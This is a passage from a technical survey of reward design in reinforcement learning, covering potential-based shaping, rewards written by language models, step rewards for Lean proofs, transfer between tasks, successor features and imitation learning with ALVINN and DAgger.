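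In the three failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. The theorem concerns discounted totals, where the per-step term makes almost no difference to which policy is best. But PPO learns from individual rewards and short sequences of them, and the agent's software also rescaled the rewards.

Adding a constant to every potential should reverse this incentive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had found that such a shift affects learning but not the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potentials by 1 everywhere except at the end of a run, so that standing still no longer earned a reward. Two of ten agents still never learned. The shift also takes nearly 1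 away from the reward for the final step into the goal. The per-step term alone doesn't explain the loops, and their cause is still unknown. The critic receives only a small patch of the grid, so it may be unable to learn values that depend on the agent's position in the whole grid.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and found that discounting the potentials made learning unstable. They removed the per-step term by setting γ to 1 in the shaping formula, though not in the rest of the algorithm, and so lost the exact guarantee.

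Their hints encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. Some agents received these hints as ordinary rewards and others received them as potentials. Both groups learned to run about equally well, and the potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their larger benefit was that they needed less tuning. When the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potentials remained fairly reliable, but a heavily weighted ordinary reward for staying upright spoiled the running, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways.

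Designers can also avoid writing a potential function by using the agent's own value estimates, which improve during training. Adamczyk and colleagues tried this in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. This approach adds no new information about the task, so it can only spread what the agent has already learned. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods that change their guidance during training in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and considers it unresolved how quickly hints can change without destabilising the learner.

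### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, questioned whether that is the right goal. They distinguished the reward by which the designer judges an agent from the reward the agent receives. An agent with limited time, memory or foresight may never reach the best policy, so its two rewards should sometimes differ.

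Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, build on this idea and write the problem as a search for the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I)

Here E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm, and L(E, R) is the policy that L produces from R. S scores how well that policy follows the instruction I. In the original version, the score is the designer's own reward. The best R depends on L, so a different learning algorithm may need a different reward. In the food-and-water experiments of Booth and colleagues, for example, changing the discount factor almost completely changed the ranking of their reward functions.

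Suppose the designer judges a robot in the nine-cell room by whether it reaches the charger, and the robot looks only one move ahead. A reward only for reaching the charger gives it no guidance until it is next to the charger. If it earns 0.3 for every move closer, it goes straight there. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) developed this use of well-chosen rewards to make up for an agent's limitations, such as planning only a few steps ahead.

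This approach can fail when the agent improves. Suppose the robot can plan indefinitely far ahead, with γ = 0.9, and moves away from the charger still carry no penalty. From the cell beside the charger, entering earns 1.3, but stepping away and back forever earns 0.27 / 0.19, or about 1.42. The reward that compensated for the first robot's inability to plan far ahead therefore keeps the second from charging. Shaping the reward with a potential would be safe for both robots, and using the optimal value function as the potential would guide the short-sighted one just as well. But the designer would have to know that function, whereas searching over rewards only requires testing what each one produces.

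### Language models that write rewards

Since 2023, large language models have done part of this search. Eureka (2023) established the approach, which Lee and colleagues describe as an evolutionary search. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each. The system keeps the best functions, and the model revises them using statistics on how much each part of the reward contributed.

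Those statistics don't record how the robot carried out a task. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package and push it gently to a target, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package there.

Lee and colleagues added a model that analyzes videos of the trained robots. Their system, Reward Design Agent, divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, describes what went wrong and rewrites the reward code. On the package task, the robot in an early version delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso. The system detected the weak hand contact and changed the code to reward forward movement only while both hands touched the package.

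On 12 tabletop robot tasks, Reward Design Agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka and 74% for detailed rewards written by people. On four harder humanoid tasks, it succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less than Eureka, while human-written rewards led to success 8% of the time. It followed instructions better than Eureka on the humanoid tasks, scoring 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores came from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model. This may favor Reward Design Agent, which uses another such model to improve its rewards, especially if both models miss the same faults.

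In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid puzzles. They trained agents either on the model's first attempt or on a version it had revised up to three times after short training runs. The table gives success rates for four of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | No hints | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
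| DoorKey-8×8: find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap: cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The average on DoorKey was 58.3%, but some reward functions worked and others failed. In a test of five functions with five random seeds each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results. One bad function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the last two puzzles, agents did best without any hints, and in FourRooms the human-written reward was the worst of the four.

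Wang and colleagues did not require the generated rewards to be potential-based, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover them. A bonus that depends only on the state is easy to turn into a potential, as Jeon and colleagues showed with their robot, but the conversion does not make the bonus a good hint.

The gain from revision is also smaller than it looks in the table, because only the revision prompt listed common mistakes. When first attempts and revisions got the same full instructions, Haiku's first attempts at DoorKey reached a 79.2% success rate, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's reached 99.5%. Across three models and two puzzles, revision raised the average success rate in five of the six cases and lowered it in the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from people telling the model in advance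 what usually goes wrong.

The automatic checks can also mislead the language model. One check warned of reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Step-by-step rewards for proofs

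In mathematics, a program can supply hints without guessing. The proof assistant Lean checks formal proofs written as sequences of steps called tactics. Language models learning to write these proofs usually receive a sparse reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. But Lean also reports where a failed proof first goes wrong, which can serve as a hint.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into rewards for individual steps. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Training combines these scores with the usual reward for the whole proof.

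On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the starting model solved 56.7% with 64 attempts per problem. Training on whole-proof rewards raised this to 57.9%, and adding step rewards raised it to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, the step rewards made no difference at 64 attempts but raised the result from 17.4% to 18.6% at 32 attempts. These gains are modest, but the step rewards require almost no extra computation because Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

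Kim and Yun explain the scores by comparing them to an ideal potential, the probability that a partial proof will become a valid one. This probability rises with each sound step and drops to zero at the first error. They don't estimate it, and they claim no formal guarantee for the scores they use instead, but they point out that the step rewards in any single proof can be written as differences of a potential that ends at zero.

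That is true, but it does not meet the theorem's condition. An accepted proof of three tactics collects 3 in step rewards, so its starting potential would have to be −3. A rejected proof that goes wrong at its third tactic collects −0.2, so its starting potential would have to be 0.2. But both proofs start from the same bare statement, and a potential must give each state one number. If the agent were maximising the sum of these scores, it could gain by padding correct proofs with extra steps. The method does not add up the scores along a proof, and average proof length stayed stable in training.

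Lean can reliably check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. In one failed attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem, the model substituted several specific numbers into the given equation. Each substitution was valid, but together they could not prove a statement about all integers. Only the last tactic, which tried to finish the proof from these cases, received the larger penalty.

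## Can learning on earlier tasks replace reward design for a new one?

An agent that has already learned one task, the source task, may need less practice and fewer hints to learn a new one, the target task. Researchers call this transfer. It can save a great deal of training, but the agent still needs some specification of the target task. If it takes that specification from the source task, it may pursue the wrong goal.

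### How to measure transfer

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) divides transfer into three steps. The agent must choose a suitable source task, learn how it relates to the target task, and apply knowledge from the source to the target. None of the surveyed methods could do all three reliably, and most relied on a person for the first two.

Taylor and Stone list five ways to compare an agent that uses transfer with one that starts from nothing.

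| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Performance at the start of the target task | Ignores all later learning |
| Asymptotic performance | Performance after learning levels off | Levelling off can take too long to observe |
| Total reward | Reward collected during training | Depends on how long training lasts |
| Transfer ratio | The gain in total reward, divided by the total without transfer | Changes if every episode pays an extra constant |
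| Time to threshold | Training time needed to reach a chosen score | Depends on the chosen score |

The total reward is the area under the learning curve. If that area is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the transfer ratio is (1,000 − 500) / 500 = 1.0. Doubling every reward leaves the ratio at 1.0. But if a fixed bonus at the end of each episode adds 500 to both areas, the ratio falls to 500 / 1,000 = 0.5, even though the agents behave as before.

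Researchers also have to decide whether to count the time spent on the source task. It belongs in the total if a designer invented that task as a training exercise, but not if the agent learned it for some other purpose.

### From three keepers to four

Keepaway is a small part of simulated robot soccer. A team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball inside a square field while a team of takers tries to win it. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a particular teammate, and earns a reward of 1 for every time step the ball stays in play. The other players follow fixed rules.

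In *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007) trained keepers in three-against-two games and then moved them to four against three. The larger game has 19 state variables instead of 13 and four actions instead of three, so the old value function doesn't fit it. They wrote a mapping between the games by hand. Holding the ball and passing to the closest or second-closest teammate each correspond to the same action in the smaller game. The new action, passing to the third-closest teammate, takes its starting values from the pass to the second-closest. The new distances and angles get their values in the same way. At first the keepers cannot tell the two longer passes apart and have to learn the difference through practice.

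The researchers counted the larger game as learned once the keepers held the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds over 1,000 episodes. The table gives the training time in simulated hours.

| Practice episodes, three against two | Practice time | Time to learn four against three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.75 | 16.95 | 19.70 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
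| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

With 3,000 practice episodes, the keepers learned the larger game in 70% less time. With 6,000, the practice itself took almost as much time as it saved. The jumpstart was small in every case. Keepers without transfer initially held the ball for 8.46 seconds on average, and those with 1,000 practice episodes initially held it for 8.92 seconds, which was not a significant difference. Measuring only the jumpstart would have missed most of the benefit.

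The mapping also affected how long the keepers needed. With 100 practice episodes, they needed 17.71 hours under the original mapping and 21.74 hours when the researchers based the new pass on holding the ball.

Transfer saved less time in another of their checks. The keepers had chosen a random action 1% of the time, following earlier research. Raising this to 5% cut the learning time without transfer from 30.84 hours to 17.57. At the same setting, keepers with 1,000 practice episodes needed 12.84 hours, or about 15.6 including the practice. Transfer now saved about 2 hours in total instead of 11, so some of the original gain came from comparing it with a badly tuned learner.

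The experiment shows that earlier learning can replace practice. Because both games also used the same reward, it doesn't test whether that learning can replace a reward function.

### Learning hints in small worlds

George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed in 2006 that an agent could learn its own shaping reward from earlier tasks. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) gives the full version, using the example of a robot that searches for a warm object in two buildings. The maps of the buildings have no states in common, so a table of values for one is useless in the other, but the robot's temperature gauge works the same way in both.

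The method therefore uses two descriptions of the robot's situation. The "problem-space" describes the particular task, for example as a position on the building's map. The "agent-space" consists of sensor readings that keep their meaning from task to task. Learning then proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent solves a small task in problem-space, which gives it a value V(s) for each state it visited.
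2. It pairs each value with the sensor readings d in that state, and fits a function L(d) that predicts the value from the readings alone.
3. It throws away the table of values, keeps L, and improves L on further small tasks.
4. In a large new task, it uses L as a first guess at the value of each state. It can put these guesses into its starting values or use them as a potential for shaping.

Konidaris and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the agent slid and turned a rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target. The agent received a reward of −1 for each action and 1,000 for touching the target. A sensor at the rod's tip measured signals from five beacons, each signal weakening with distance. One beacon was always on the target, and the other four were placed at random. The agent had to discover which beacon to follow.

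The agents trained in worlds of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and were then tested in one of 40 by 40, where the best solution takes 69 actions. Without transfer, an agent needed more than 100,000 actions to reach the target for the first time. Training in a single small world reduced this to about 70,000 at most, and training in six reduced it to between 20,000 and 40,000. The benefit was limited to the first few episodes, and agents with learned hints needed about as many episodes as the others to settle on a good route.

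In Keepaway, the same method cut the time to learn four against three from 5.56 hours to 1.42, but only after 14.76 hours of practice with three against two. When practice time was included, no amount of practice reduced the total for four against three. For five against four, 1,000 episodes of the smallest game lowered the total from 7.49 hours to 5.80. These times are not comparable with those of Taylor and colleagues, because the field and the target scores were different.

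L predicts value only if the tasks are "reward-linked", meaning that they all reward the same thing. The rod agent learned that a strong signal from the first beacon predicts high value, because the target had always been at that beacon. When the researchers moved the beacon to a random place in the test world, some agents took nearly four times as long to first reach the target, and agents with more training did worse. They could still learn the task eventually, because L gave them only an initial estimate of value.

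This method doesn't need hand-written hints, but a designer still has to choose the robot's sensors. A designer who picks a temperature gauge assumes that warmth will mean the same thing in every building.

### Separating the world from the reward

A value function combines knowledge of how the environment behaves with knowledge of what is rewarded. If only the reward changes, the knowledge of the environment is still correct. Taylor and Stone describe an early method for reusing it, which Atkeson and Santamaria published in 1997. The agent saves its learned model of the transitions and plans again for each new reward. Successor features avoid most of this planning.

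Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

Here φ is a list of numbers describing what happened in the step, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Substituting this into the definition of Q for a fixed policy gives

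Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

where E is the average over everything that might happen, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features at successive steps. The weights can move outside the average because they stay the same at every step. The remaining part, ψ(s, a), is the list of successor features. Each entry predicts the discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy. The predictions obey an equation of the same form as the one for values,

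ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, a′)]

with a′ the policy's action in s′. An agent can therefore learn ψ with the same methods that it uses to learn values. When the reward changes, it keeps ψ and replaces w.

For example, a robot has one policy for collecting bottles and another for collecting cans. The first feature is 1 when it picks up a bottle, and the second is 1 when it picks up a can. In its current state, the best first action under the bottle policy has ψ = (0.9, 0), and the best under the can policy has ψ = (0, 0.8). Suppose the owner now sets the reward to −1 per bottle and 2 per can, so w = (−1, 2). The bottle policy's action then has a value of 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 and the can policy's has a value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the robot goes for the can without further training.

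It can also do better than either policy alone. Suppose w = (1, 1). The bottle policy scores 0.9 and the can policy 0.8, so the robot starts with the bottle. Once it has the bottle, the bottle policy is expected to earn no more reward, while the can policy is still expected to collect a can, so the robot switches to the can policy and collects both.

Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement. In every state, the agent looks at each action's value under all its stored policies and takes the action with the highest value it finds. If the values are exact, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy from any starting point. The reason is that the agent can always carry on with the policy that looked best a step earlier, and it switches only when another one predicts at least as much. If every value may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee becomes

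Q(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

where the Q on the left belongs to the combined policy and the maximum is over the stored policies' true values Qᵢ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.2. With γ = 0.99 it can reach 2, because small errors can add up over many steps.

The guarantee compares the agent only with its stored policies. If the new reward requires a skill that none of them has, the agent may perform far worse than the best policy until it learns more. The method also assumes that the transitions stay the same. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods address the separate problem of reusing a reward in an environment with different transitions.

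The method also needs weights, which a person can state or the agent can work out from rewards in the new task. If picking up a bottle earns −1 and picking up a can earns 2, two observations are enough. Those observations still require a reward function for the new task, so the method makes a reward function quicker to use but no easier to write.

The features also limit which rewards can be expressed. If the owner cares about noise and no feature measures it, no choice of weights can fully express the owner's wishes. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, but the guarantees weaken as the gap between the true reward and the closest available one grows. If that gap is at most 0.05 per step and γ is 0.9, the error in any policy's value is at most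 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. An error of 5 for waking the neighbours would raise this bound to 50, which is too loose to be useful.

### Goals as inputs, and failures as practice

Many tasks amount to reaching a particular state, and a designer can write one reward rule for all of them. The agent receives a goal g along with the state and earns 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise. Its value function, V(s, g), gives the value of state s when the goal is g. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single neural network to estimate these values and found that it could generalise to goals it had not trained on.

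This reward is sparse, so an agent that never reaches its goal still learns nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by changing the goal after the run. Suppose the robot in the nine-cell room sets out for the charger and ends up in the centre. The run earned 0 for the goal "reach the charger", but the same moves would have earned 1 for the goal "reach the centre". The agent stores the run under both goals and learns from both. This works because the robot's goal doesn't affect where its moves take it, and because the program can recalculate the reward for any goal.

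One test used a row of switches. The agent flips one switch at a time and receives a penalty of 1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping practically never succeeds. A standard Q-learning agent with a neural network solved the task with at most 13 switches, but with hindsight it solved the task with 50.

The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, using a reward that depended only on whether the object had reached its target. When the researchers tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, the arm learned none of the three tasks, with or without hindsight. They suggested that the distance rewards did not match the actual test of success, and that penalizing the arm for moving the object the wrong way may have discouraged it from touching the object at all.

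Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. An agent that throws a die and always relabels its goal as the number that came up would learn that a throw produces the goal number. Also training on the runs with their original goals reduces this error but does not always remove it.

Hindsight removes the need for hints, but the designer still has to write the test for success. For a box on a table, the test can simply check whether the box is within a few centimetres of its target. Such a test checks only where an object ends up, so the humanoid that threw its package in the Eureka experiment would pass if the package landed in the right place.

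### Agents that accept a new reward without training

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, combined the idea behind successor features with a goal-like input. Before anyone specifies a task, their agent learns a list of features B(s) for each state and a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z. To give the agent a task, a person or program assigns a reward to each state in a stored sample. The agent then calculates

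z = the average of R(s)B(s) over the sample

and follows the policy with that label. Barreto and colleagues' agent chooses among a handful of stored policies, while this one has a policy ready for every z. If the learned features are good enough, the policy will be close to the best one for the reward.

By 2025, researchers had applied this approach to humanoid bodies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo without task rewards, using recordings of human movement to keep its behaviour natural. It could then follow a new reward function, hold a given pose or copy a movement without further training, and it performed competitively with agents trained for each task. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did the same with a physical humanoid robot. An agent's first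 attempt at a new reward is usually not the best it can do, and *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) improved on it within a few tens of episodes by searching among the policies the agent already had.

These agents come closest to making training on each new task unnecessary because they take the reward function as an input. They will therefore act on a bad reward as readily as on a good one. Given one of the self-driving reward functions that favoured a crash over staying parked, a pretrained agent would immediately favour the crash too. Designers can try out a reward with a short calculation instead of a full training run. This makes it faster to find mistakes that show up in the agent's behaviour, but only if somebody looks in the situations where those mistakes appear.

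### When earlier learning gets in the way

Transfer can also leave an agent worse off than learning from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. Taylor and colleagues produced it with Giveaway, a game with the same field, players and actions as Keepaway. In Giveaway, the keepers receive a reward of -1 for each time step the ball stays in play, so they do best by giving the ball to the takers. Keepers who had practised three-against-two Giveaway for 3,000 episodes needed 32.94 hours to learn four-against-three Keepaway, while keepers with no practice needed 30.84 hours.

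Training on Knight Joust first helped, even though it looks far less like Keepaway than Giveaway does. In Knight Joust, a piece crosses a board one square at a time or with a knight's jump, while an opponent tries to catch it. The researchers matched moving forward with holding the ball, and jumping with passing. After 50,000 episodes of Knight Joust, which took about 20 seconds of computing, the keepers learned Keepaway in 18.90 hours on average, but the results varied widely between runs. Keeping away from an opponent is useful in both games, while Giveaway shares almost everything with Keepaway except the reward.

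Reversing the sign of the learned values doesn't fix the mismatch. A keeper trained in Keepaway typically holds the ball until a taker comes within about 6 metres and then passes. With the signs reversed, it would keep passing until a taker came that close, so the game would last much longer than if it held the ball until a taker took it. The learned values measure how well each action works if the keeper plays good Keepaway afterwards, so the action with the lowest value may not be a good move in Giveaway. Successor features have the same limitation. An agent whose only stored policy was a good Keepaway policy would make the same mistake when given a weight of −1 on time. The theorem would guarantee only that it does no worse at Giveaway than the Keepaway policy does.

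Taylor and Stone give a simpler example with two corridors. In both, the agent walks east to a junction, then turns north or south into a room that it cannot leave. In the source task, the north room gives a reward of 1 per step and the south room gives none. In the target task, the rewards are swapped. The best policies for the two tasks differ in only one state, the junction. An agent that copies its old policy walks the corridor correctly but then gets stuck in the room with no reward.

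The agent could not tell the two corridors apart by comparing their transitions, which are identical. MASTER, a program in the survey, judges how similar two tasks are by testing whether a model of one predicts the transitions in the other, so it would find a perfect match. Comparing the rewards as well would reveal the difference, but the agent would first need to know the target task's reward. The one theoretical analysis that Taylor and Stone found calculates how well the best policy for one task will perform in another, but it needs a full model of both tasks, and the calculation may take longer than learning the target task directly.

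OpenAI suggested remedying the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners by giving it experience of other racing games. The boat would then probably start by racing to the finish. If it kept training on the game's points, its earlier learning would serve only as a first guess at the values, and with enough exploration it could still discover that circling in the lagoon scores more. Stopping the training early might keep the boat on course, but only because the earlier games had rewarded finishing. Its behaviour would therefore depend on reward functions that other designers wrote.

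## Can an agent simply copy a demonstrator?

Copying a person requires no reward function, not even one from an earlier task. The agent learns from demonstrations to predict which action the person took in each state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of gripping a wet cup, which most people can demonstrate even though few could write a rule for how firmly to hold it.

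This method is called behavioural cloning, and it is ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

L = the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded states and actions

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. An example contributes 0.105 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if that probability is 0.1. The formula contains no rewards or transitions, so the agent doesn't have to act during training.

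Suppose a person steers the robot in the nine-cell room up, up, right and right to the charger. The robot can learn this route from a single recording. But the recording contains no examples from the four cells off the route, so if the robot ends up in one of them, it must guess its next move.

### ALVINN and the shifted camera images

The first well-known driving system of this kind was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a version that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right and one for the road's brightness.

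This version learned from 1,200 artificial road images rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau wrote a program that drew the images and calculated the correct steering direction for each. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. But drawing the images took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle curves became unreliable on a sharp one.

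Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported that ALVINN could instead learn from a human driver in under five minutes. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains the new difficulty this created. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so a network that drifts towards the edge has no recorded example of how to get back.

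Pomerleau solved this by altering the images. For each camera image, a program produced 14 more that showed the road as if the van were further left or right, in steps of 0.25 metres up to 1.75 metres each way. It also corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift, so that the van would return to the centre. After about 50 rounds of training, with the person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

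Only one in 15 of these new examples contained an action that the driver had taken. Pomerleau's program calculated the actions in the other 14 from the geometry of the road, so the knowledge of how to recover came from the designer.

### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this gap in the data can harm performance. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step t, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits at that step. Let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps, so that ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε.

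Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in states like those in the data. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After a mistake it may be in states that the demonstrator never visited, and nothing limits how badly it does there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. So

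extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling T to 200 quadruples the bound to 40, but would only double the extra cost from isolated mistakes to 0.2.

The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. If the clone makes all its mistakes at the first step, where it goes wrong 10% of the time and can never recover, its average error is still 0.001 and its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If equally irreversible mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the cost is about 4.9.

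### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of good driving don't fill the gap, because they show the same states again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data where the learner goes instead. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

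1. The demonstrator does the task, and the agent clones the recordings.
2. The agent runs its cloned policy while a program records the states it reaches, including those after a mistake.
3. The demonstrator gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

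With enough rounds and enough data in each, the algorithm finds a policy for which

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε + a constant

The constant doesn't grow with T. ε now means the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type achieves over the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. On a wide road a good driver soon recovers, so u might be 2, and with ε = 0.001 and T = 100 the middle term is 0.2. On a cliff edge, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so u is close to T and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

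Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned it from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving did not reduce falls. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each with one lap of data.

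In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone had no examples of Mario standing right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's agent also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labelled those positions, and the agent learned to jump free. It averaged about 3,000 units of travel per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

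This approach needs a demonstrator who stays available and can label states that the learner reached. A planning program can do this easily. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is hard for people, because they have to supply quick, precise controls without feeling the vehicle respond. Training on a real road also means letting the learner make mistakes there.

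Spencer and colleagues also explain why plain cloning often works without this help. If the policy can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly and there is enough data, ε shrinks towards zero, so few errors remain to compound. They found that the popular imitation benchmarks of the time were all this easy. In the hardest tasks, the policy cannot match the demonstrator and the learner reaches some states that the demonstrator never visits, so it needs new labels.

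In the intermediate case, the demonstrator visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Suppose no state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the demonstrator's. Cloning then falls short of the demonstrator's performance by at most TCuε, which is 1 in the running example if C = 10 and u = 1. Spencer and colleagues showed that a simulator can remove the factor C by revealing which states the learner visits, so that training can give more weight to demonstrations from those states. Adversarial imitation, the subject of a later section, also replaces the demonstrator's help with practice in the environment.

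### Does the length of the task matter after all?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much a clone loses after training on n demonstrations, and found a much better bound for the logarithmic loss L above. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the sum of their logarithms measures how well the policy predicts the whole run. Minimising L therefore limits the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the run, and the analysis does not need to multiply a per-step error by T twice.

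For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, the result is

return of the demonstrator − return of the clone ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 0.14, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, but still not to T².

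Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, including DAgger, can improve on this dependence for every set of candidate policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clones did no worse in longer runs once the total reward was on the same scale, which agreed with the theory.

This result requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates and one set of parameters to serve all the steps, as in most neural networks. If the policy uses separate parameters for every step, the loss depends on T again and DAgger can still help. Demonstrators who vary their actions at random are also harder to copy. The loss then generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations.

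### Why steering is harder to copy than chess

A program can copy a chess move exactly, but its copy of a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, so researchers have to analyze how a small deviation grows instead of counting mistakes. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is almost 13,800 times as large after 100 steps.

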